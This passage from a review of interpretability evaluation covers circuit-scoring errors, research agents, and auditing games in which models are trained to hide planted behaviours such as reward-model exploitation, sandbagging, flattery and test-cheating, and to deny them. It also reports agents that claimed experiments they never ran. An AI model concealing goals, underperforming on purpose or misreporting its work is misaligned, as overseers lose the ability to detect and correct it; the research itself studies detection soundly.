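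Methods that estimate effects from gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two other strategies were particularly effective in a later competition based on the benchmark. Some teams combined several methods, and others discarded components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable. Stability is useful for finding unknown circuits because it can be measured without a reference.

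### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

All of these searches use a score to decide what to keep, so a better search won't help if the score ranks circuits wrongly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether scores rank circuits correctly on 14 tasks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). Four tasks use pretrained language models (IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronym completion), and the other ten use networks from *InterpBench*.

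They always compared two circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would usually behave more like the full model. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. They also calculated a score they call Q, the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, mistakes included. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of prompts completed with a valid later year. When measuring Q, they always replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. They treated the circuit with the lower Q as the worse one and counted a misranking when it had the higher faithfulness.

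"Worse" therefore means worse at reproducing the model's answers, and a circuit can be worse in this sense while matching the model's probabilities more closely. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%, one circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but answers "John", while the second answers "Mary", as the model does, but has a divergence of 0.49. By Geng and colleagues' criterion the first circuit is worse on this prompt, though many people would call it the better account of the model. They acknowledge that the two measures can disagree, and ask how often this leads to a bad choice.

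#### Altered circuits and discovered circuits

In the first experiment, they randomly altered the reference circuits, swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the components for ones outside the circuit. No search algorithm was involved, so any misranking had to come from the scoring. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the scoring misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% on the *InterpBench* tasks. Using zeros instead raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%.

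The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that selects connections. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task with different random seeds, then compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The table gives the results for the four language-model tasks. The last column shows the average difference in Q for pairs where the score was wrong, meaning that the higher-scoring circuit had the lower Q.

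| Method | Misranked, signals from other prompts | Misranked, average signals | Misranked, zeros | Average loss, signals from other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

With signals from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs. Other measures of faithfulness did no better. Pooled across the methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and a difference in probabilities 17.6%. Agreement among the measures did not guarantee a correct ranking either, since all of them ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%) across the three kinds of replacement.

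Despite these error rates, the score does contain useful information, since choosing at random would misrank about half of all pairs that aren't tied. The average losses are also small, at 0.9 to 2 points. That amounts to roughly three to six of the 300 runs for each circuit, which came from 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement signals. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in this experiment, so some of the misrankings may be chance differences between almost equally good circuits. The higher rates for average signals and zeros are also partly expected, because Q always uses signals from other prompts. But some errors were large, with a loss of at least five points in 144 of the 1,354 comparisons in which every measure was wrong.

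#### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues blame the misrankings on what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model. When researchers replace those signals, the components compute under unfamiliar conditions, and the circuit that performs best under those conditions may not be the one that best reproduces the model.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point (3.4 on average). They left the circuits unchanged, restored the original signals to some of the excluded connections, and recalculated the scores. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which the replacement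 signals had come from other prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that replacement signals contributed to these errors. It doesn't show that these signals cause 96% of all misrankings, because the 100 pairs were selected for being persistent. A search with 50 attempts also has many chances to reverse a ranking, although the second set of prompts rules out reversals that fit only the first. Geng and colleagues note that the restored signals may contain information the circuit could not have computed itself, so they present restoration as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

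#### Behaviour and mechanism

A circuit can give the same answers as the full model without containing the mechanism the model uses. Geng and colleagues state this limit, and their results illustrate it. In nine of the ten *InterpBench* tasks, the circuits found by EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the built-in circuit, so Q alone would rank them above the real mechanism. In one task they averaged 100%, while the built-in circuit reached 97.8%.

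Those circuits may still contain the mechanism. To run the built-in circuits in their system, Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing connection of each component, which in one task meant 587 connections instead of 30. A competing circuit of the same size could replace the useless connections with helpful ones. Q does not show whether a circuit does this or reaches the same answers in a different way. The experiment therefore shows that faithfulness can misrank circuits by their behaviour, but not how often it misranks them by their mechanism.

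### Testing again and again

Researchers usually check results as they come in, stop when the evidence seems strong enough, and concentrate on suspected failures, rather than running one test of fixed size. These practices can make an ordinary margin of error too small. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) adapts statistical methods that account for them.

Suppose each test gives a score between 0 and 1. After n tests chosen in advance, the true average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. To let researchers look after every test, Asiaee replaces δ with a smaller allowance for each look:

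δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

These allowances add up to δ however long the testing continues. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, the margin grows from 0.030 to 0.070. Because the scores often vary little, a more elaborate method can reduce the margin to about 0.005 for circuits on the IOI task.

Weighting the tests lets a researcher concentrate on likely failures. For example, if one kind of intervention should make up 1% of the tests, the researcher can reserve 30% of the tests for it and draw the rest from the original mix, which raises its share to 30.7%. Each test of that kind then gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, and every other test gets a weight of 1.43, so the weighted average still describes the original mix. In Asiaee's experiments, this concentration helped find failures but didn't help confirm a high score sooner.

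Such methods could show which of Geng and colleagues' misrankings are more than chance, particularly if the researcher runs the same tests on both circuits and analyses the difference between their results. Anyone who picks the best of many circuits also has to allow for the number of candidates. Asiaee's simplest correction divides δ by that number.

The guarantee covers only the score and the mix of tests that the researcher has specified. On the IOI task, Asiaee measured how much of the normal behaviour returns when a circuit's original signals are put back into a run on a corrupted prompt. A circuit of 3 heads restored 96% and one of 13 heads restored 97%, and both passed a threshold of 90% after little more than 100 tests. The guarantee is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the three heads are the whole circuit. In a separate experiment, Asiaee reduced one layer of a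 digit classifier from 512 units to 256. The reduced version agreed with the original in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says that the method does not establish whether a score captures the true mechanism. A guarantee for IOI prompts also doesn't apply to a new task, since that is a different population of tests.

### Setting a method or exposing a faulty score

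Tuning on a known circuit assumes that the unknown one resembles it in the ways that matter. This may be reasonable for broad choices among similar tasks, since KL divergence with signals from other prompts suited all three of ACDC's language tasks. The choice of method transfers less reliably. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, Edge-SP had the highest average Q on Greater-Than and docstrings. A researcher who chose it for that reason and then applied it to acronyms would have obtained circuits that gave the model's answer 33% of the time, compared with 83–86% for the other three methods. There is even less reason to expect an exact threshold to transfer.

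Showing that a score is faulty takes less evidence, because one clear failure means it can't be relied on without further checks. On one *InterpBench* task, Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuit with altered versions, replacing activations with zeros. In 72% of these comparisons, the circuit that matched the model less well got the higher score, and its match was 61 points worse on average. This result counts against using zeros to judge circuits when the correct circuit is unknown, even if no language model contains a circuit like the one tested.

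Known circuits are more useful for rejecting scores and settings than for choosing the final ones, because they are easy cases, and failing an easy case is stronger evidence than passing one. On a new task, researchers can still vary the threshold and the replacement signals among the settings that passed, and report which parts of the circuit remain. If a component appears only at one threshold or with one kind of replacement, they have little reason to trust it. A component that appears under every setting is better supported, though all the settings may share a fault that no known circuit has revealed.

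## Whether automated investigators can find what nobody has told them to look for

Published circuits are even weaker tests for research agents than for search algorithms such as ACDC, because an agent may remember the published answer. Memory would not help it with a model that nobody has studied.

### Explaining circuits that people have already explained

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Tal Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuit analyses. Two concern the IOI task, in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia-160M. The others cover Greater-Than, acronyms, the colours of objects, and entity tracking, in which a model has to remember which box holds which item. The agent received a list of each circuit's components and 20 prompts, and had to explain what every component does. It did not have to find the circuits itself.

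In each round, the agent reads its latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses its next experiments. It can patch activations, inspect where a head attends, and translate activations from the middle of the model into predicted words. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which published explanation each description matched.

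The baseline was the same model, but it couldn't run its own experiments. It received a fixed set of results, including patches with randomly chosen comparison prompts, and explained each component in a single pass. Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations and did about equally well. Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent's method. On the IOI task, for example, it wrote new sentences about talking instead of giving, to check whether a head depended on the verb. Comparing final answers doesn't measure this kind of checking. But it's also possible that the extra experiments added little on these tasks.

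Some of the disagreements came from inaccurate published answers, which make an agent lose marks for describing a head correctly. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They also found heads in the entity-tracking circuit that did not consistently match their published role.

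Memorisation is a more serious problem. Like GPT-5, Claude could describe the IOI circuit from memory, and it listed the exact heads. But during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its answers were imperfect, so someone reading its reports would have had little reason to suspect memorisation. For entity tracking, Claude did not claim to know the published result, but it guessed a similar algorithm without running anything.

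To find out whether the systems used their evidence, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced it with noise:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Once α exceeded 0.7, both systems did much worse on the IOI task, so they were not relying on recall alone. At lower noise, their accuracy hardly changed. They may have filled the gaps from memory, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. At α = 0.6, a word with a true probability of 90% still has a probability of at least 36%, and it will probably stand out across many prompts if the shuffling raises the probability of a different word each time. The test therefore can't measure how much recall helped.

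### Swapping components instead of consulting a reference

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies from there. The researchers swapped each set separately, measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, and averaged the two measurements.

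They then checked whether heads in the same group were closer to one another than to heads in other groups. For one head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. If the two distances are swapped, it is −0.2. The table gives the average scores for five of the six tasks. Its last column gives the rank correlation, across repeated runs, between this score and agreement with the published groups.

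| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass baseline | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the score measures something real. Researchers could use it to choose among several runs of an agent on a new circuit. It is unclear how far they should rely on it, because the correlation ranges from strong to almost zero across tasks. The task with almost no correlation is the one with the doubtful "previous-token" head, so errors in the published groups may be part of the reason, though one head out of 14 can't explain much.

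The score measures only the agent's groups, not its descriptions of them. An agent that correctly grouped the name mover heads but described them as punctuation heads would lose no points. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept.

### Circuits with unpublished explanations

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the risk that agents would recall known answers by testing them on 84 small networks from *InterpBench*, leaving out the two that follow the IOI circuit. Researchers had trained the networks to follow known programs, so Khan and colleagues could write down the true role of each of the 163 components.

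Their agent observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. At the end it assigns each component to one of five categories and describes both the component's role and what the whole network does. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. The table compares four models as the agent. Its last row comes from a separate test on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers.

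| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Networks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
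| Llama components explained correctly | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that always chose the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The three strongest models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans often tested only part of the claim.

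The scores depend little on testing. When Khan and colleagues removed that stage, the share of networks described correctly fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave Claude Code, a general programming agent, the same information for 31 of the networks without prescribing a procedure. It described the networks' tasks correctly as often as their own agent did (77%), but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. An agent is less likely to recall the answer when a circuit has no published explanation, but it can still guess a simple program from its behaviour.

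The Llama test is closer to real use. Gemini described more of the small networks correctly than the other two agents did, but it explained only one of the ten Llama components because it often mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models reliably. Still, someone who chose an agent by its success on the small networks would have picked the one that did worst of the three on this circuit.

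### Starting from a broad question

All these agents began with a list of components to explain. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) point out that most existing methods assume the feature of interest is already known. But someone may have only a broad question, such as which features concern safety, and thousands of SAE latents to search. In their system, InterpAgent, one agent looks for candidate latents and another explains them.

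The finder collects prompts from different groups, such as Spanish and other languages, and records how active every latent is on each prompt. A statistical test then picks out latents that are much more active in one group than in the rest. Many of these candidates are weak, so a language model screens them and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. On Google's Gemma 2 models, the finder identified latents for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful requests. In another model, which has unusually sparse weights, it recovered individual neurons that other researchers had found by hand.

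This makes it much easier to find where a model represents a known concept. But the finder needs prompts with group labels, so a person or model must already have thought of the contrast between the groups. In a safety test, the user supplied the topic by asking for a feature concerning hazardous content and mentioning explosives. Suppressing the feature that the system found made Gemma less likely to refuse a dangerous request, without affecting its refusal of an unrelated one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

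The second agent revises a description up to four times, testing it on prompts that should activate the latent and similar ones that should not. For example, it started with a description about technology and troubleshooting and found that the latent responded to informal French. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked above the original for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence of improvement, because the ranking includes four revised descriptions and only one original, so a revised one would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, the figure was only 64%, so the original did better than chance. The ranking also uses scores that guide the revisions, so it has the same weaknesses as other description scores.

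### Checking the agents' research

Researchers can check whether an agent's experiments support its conclusion even when nobody knows the right answer. In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argued that trusting agents' research had become harder than getting agents to do it. In some cases, an agent reported that it had removed components to test their importance, but its code contained no such experiment. In another case, an agent's "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component appeared in the agent's own list.

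In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, including Tan, had AI agents do this checking. Their system, MechEvalAgent, compares a report with the code behind it, reruns the experiments, and tries to apply the findings to new data, models or tasks. They tested it on 30 projects. Agents carried out ten replications of published work and ten open-ended studies, such as a search for a circuit that handles sarcasm. People wrote the other ten.

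More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the reviewers had missed. Its judgements agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% on average when it could not run the code. In one project, an agent that had used only some of the examples reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms. The repeated experiment gave 0.72.

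Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run found one. This catches more real problems but also more false ones. Three of the authors served as the human reviewers, with only one reviewer per project. They rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. Tan admitted that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

A check like this can expose a claim the experiments don't support, but an agent could pass every item on the checklist and still overlook the mechanism that matters most. To measure what agents overlook, researchers need models that they know contain something to find.

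### Hiding something for an investigator to find

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and keep it secret from the investigators, publishing it only after the test so that no published account gives the answer away. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in an auditing game for human teams. They trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective.

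Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another game in 2025, on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that the auditors received two sandbagging models and three harmless ones and classified only one of the five correctly.

People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses a research agent as the investigator. The benchmark contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that display it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. They trained some only to imitate answers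 that revealed nothing, and for the others they also penalised confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can talk to the model and usually has one extra tool. It makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool has a second language model write the openings of many texts, which the model under investigation continues outside the usual chat format. With two similar tools, which also use only the model's inputs and outputs, the investigator succeeded in 53.2% and 51.6% of runs.

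Five other tools used the model's activations, including SAE latents, two kinds of steering and a decoder that describes activations in words. The table shows how these tools changed the investigator's success on average.

| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from using internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
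| Documents | Penalties as well | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties as well | Down 3.8 points |

A tool can make an agent worse at investigating by distracting it. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. An agent can also fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

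#### Whether the tuning carried over

Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to tune their tools, choosing settings such as the steering strengths and the cut-off for discarding incoherent SAE latents. The 12 models covered six of the 14 behaviours and both ways of planting them, but included none of the models with the stricter training against confession. Full investigations were too expensive for tuning, so the team mostly checked whether a tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. That check can mislead, as the programming example shows, because an agent may not know how to use the evidence in the output.

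The gains did not carry over to models with the stricter training. Including a type of model among the 12 was not enough either. Half of the 12 were trained on conversations, yet the internal tools hardly helped with models of that type.

Results for individual behaviours also hint that the tuning was specific to the behaviours it used. With access to SAE latents, the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them, but this was one of the 12 models used for tuning. Neither the programming cheat nor the bias towards Anthropic researchers was among the six tuning behaviours. The SAE latents did not lead the agent to the cheat, and no internal tool helped with the bias, although a tool that makes the model write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. These are selected cases, and comparing the average gains on the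 six tuning behaviours with those on the other eight would be a much better test.

The scoring is also more generous than a real audit, because a run can succeed with nine of its ten guesses wrong, and a real auditor would have no answer key to pick out the right one. Every model in *AuditBench* also has a planted behaviour, so the investigator never has to decide whether there is anything to find. The sandbagging game did include harmless models, and the auditors were bad at telling them apart from the others.

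### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a general language model into a finished product. An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can look for whatever changed, without naming a behaviour in advance. Barez and colleagues call this model diffing and say it can reveal unexpected features.

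Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues propose, needs only the models' outputs. It runs both models on ordinary web text and calculates how much fine-tuning raised the logit of each possible next token v after a text x:

Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original model

For each position in the text, the method records the tokens whose logits increased most, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. Suppose fine-tuning on recipes raises the logit of "cake" from −2 to 1 in a sentence about the weather. The model still won't write "cake" there, but if the same thing happens in thousands of sentences, the word will rise to the top of the ranking.

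On models with dozens of planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them. Kocher and colleagues also used a version that groups tokens that increase in the same places. In a model that had learned false facts about baking and code comments, it found a group for each topic and another made up almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters. These fragments came from the headings of the invented training documents, so the method had found something nobody meant to plant.

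The user still has to choose how many tokens to keep, how many groups to form and which texts to run. In one case, a model's behaviour depended on the language of the user's question, and a multilingual collection of texts revealed changes that the usual web text had not.

Researchers can also compare the models' internal features. A crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, learns a single dictionary for two models. If a latent has a strong direction in one model and almost none in the other, it may represent something that only one model has learned. But the crosscoder itself can produce some of the apparent differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy test with known shared and separate features. A difference in how often latents were active appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but disappeared when it had 4,096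 latents for 450 features.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a version for small changes and reports that it isolates them without false positives. However, its comparison with other methods counts a method as producing a false positive if none of the method's latents can be shown to affect the planted behaviour, which is closer to a miss than a false alarm. Separate tests provide better support. Latents outside the group the method selected did not change the behaviour, and the group stood out only when the models really differed.

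### Decoders that answer questions about activations

An activation decoder is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train such decoders on about a million examples with known answers. The decoders learn three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model received, judging whether a text has a certain property, and predicting the words before or after the activations they are given.

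To ask a question, a researcher takes an activation v from the model under investigation and adds it to the decoder's own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so the decoder can accept activations of any size.

This tests whether tuning on known answers carries over to a different kind of problem. The decoders' training included no activations from fine-tuned models, yet they could sometimes reveal secrets that fine-tuning had planted. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The decoder identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal information. In another, a model followed a coded instruction that it would not disclose, and the decoder was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In two of three such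 tests, the decoder matched or beat the best methods that had no internal access.

More varied training usually helped. When Karvonen and colleagues added more kinds of training question, 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test did best with the full mixture. A smaller experiment suggested that variety helped even when the number of examples stayed the same. This supports the idea behind rewarding methods for success on held-out tasks, though the researchers trained a decoder on questions and did not search for new methods.

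The questions about secrets already specified the kind of answer the decoder should give. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two versions of each question and used the one that did better on validation examples. In a test that required less prior knowledge, they subtracted the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned model and asked the decoder to describe what was happening in the text. The decoder could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, and did about as well as a method that needed roughly 100 trials per task to tune its steering strength.

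The decoder's main weakness is that it produces an answer even when it has no basis for one. In a test on invented people, researchers taught models facts such as a person's favourite food, then gave the decoder activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. With openly available models, about 14% of its answers were right, and an auditor who doesn't already know the facts can't tell which ones. In *AuditBench*, giving the investigator a decoder improved its results on eight of the 14 behaviours, so decoders are useful for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can test.

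### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Planted behaviours usually come from narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model in only a few ways. Julian Minder and colleagues argue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that this makes the behaviours unrealistically easy to detect. After such training, a model's activations shift towards the training topic even on unrelated text. An investigator can average the shift and identify the topic without finding out when the behaviour occurs.

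Mixing in unrelated data weakens the traces, as it should if they come from the narrowness of the training. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with Minder and colleagues' older method, varying the amount of unrelated data from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning data. The older method got worse as more unrelated data was added. Diff Mining did better at every level, partly because it can use small changes in the probabilities of unlikely words. As a similar precaution, Karvonen and colleagues made general conversation 90% of the training data for some of their secret-keeping models.

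The investigator's success in *AuditBench* also depended on how the model was trained. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. The text-continuation tool was especially good at exposing models trained on documents, as expected, since it asks them to continue documents. Tuning on these models would favour a tool that suits the way researchers planted the behaviour.

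Natural behaviours need not always be harder to find. A model that flatters everyone has probably had no special training to hide it, whereas the models in *AuditBench* had learned to deny their behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues still suspect that behaviours that emerge more diffusely would be harder to detect than the ones they planted. None of these studies compares planted and natural versions of the same behaviour, so the size of any difference is unknown. The results so far give reason to be cautious about high success rates on narrowly trained models, but little basis for adjusting those rates by a particular amount.

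### Unexpected findings in real models

In real models, an investigator may find something true that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may report existing quirks of Llama, which the benchmark counts as wrong guesses. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a case in which two automated methods, one of which used an SAE, reported a by-product of training and missed the intended change. Researchers had trained a model to assume that its user was a woman, but the methods reported, accurately, that its answers had become shorter and less detailed.

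The same two methods also compared a preview of Google's Gemini with the stable release and found differences that nobody had documented. This comes close to an unprompted discovery in a real product. But the differences were in the models' answers, and the method without an SAE found them too, so internal analysis wasn't necessary. Internal analysis did play an important part in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the researchers already suspected that the model was recognising tests.

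*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends internal comparison to models with different designs, in the hope of finding "unknown unknowns" in new models. It recommends using the method first and following it with other tests, because a crosscoder can miss features that only one model has.

An agent has found something unexpected inside a real model, though on a very small scale. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, the agent's experiments on Pythia-160M cast doubt on a head's published "previous-token" label, although nobody had asked it to look for a mistake in the published account. The agent knew which head to examine and what task it served. The researchers could check the finding with a simple count, but no such count would confirm that a model had a hidden goal.
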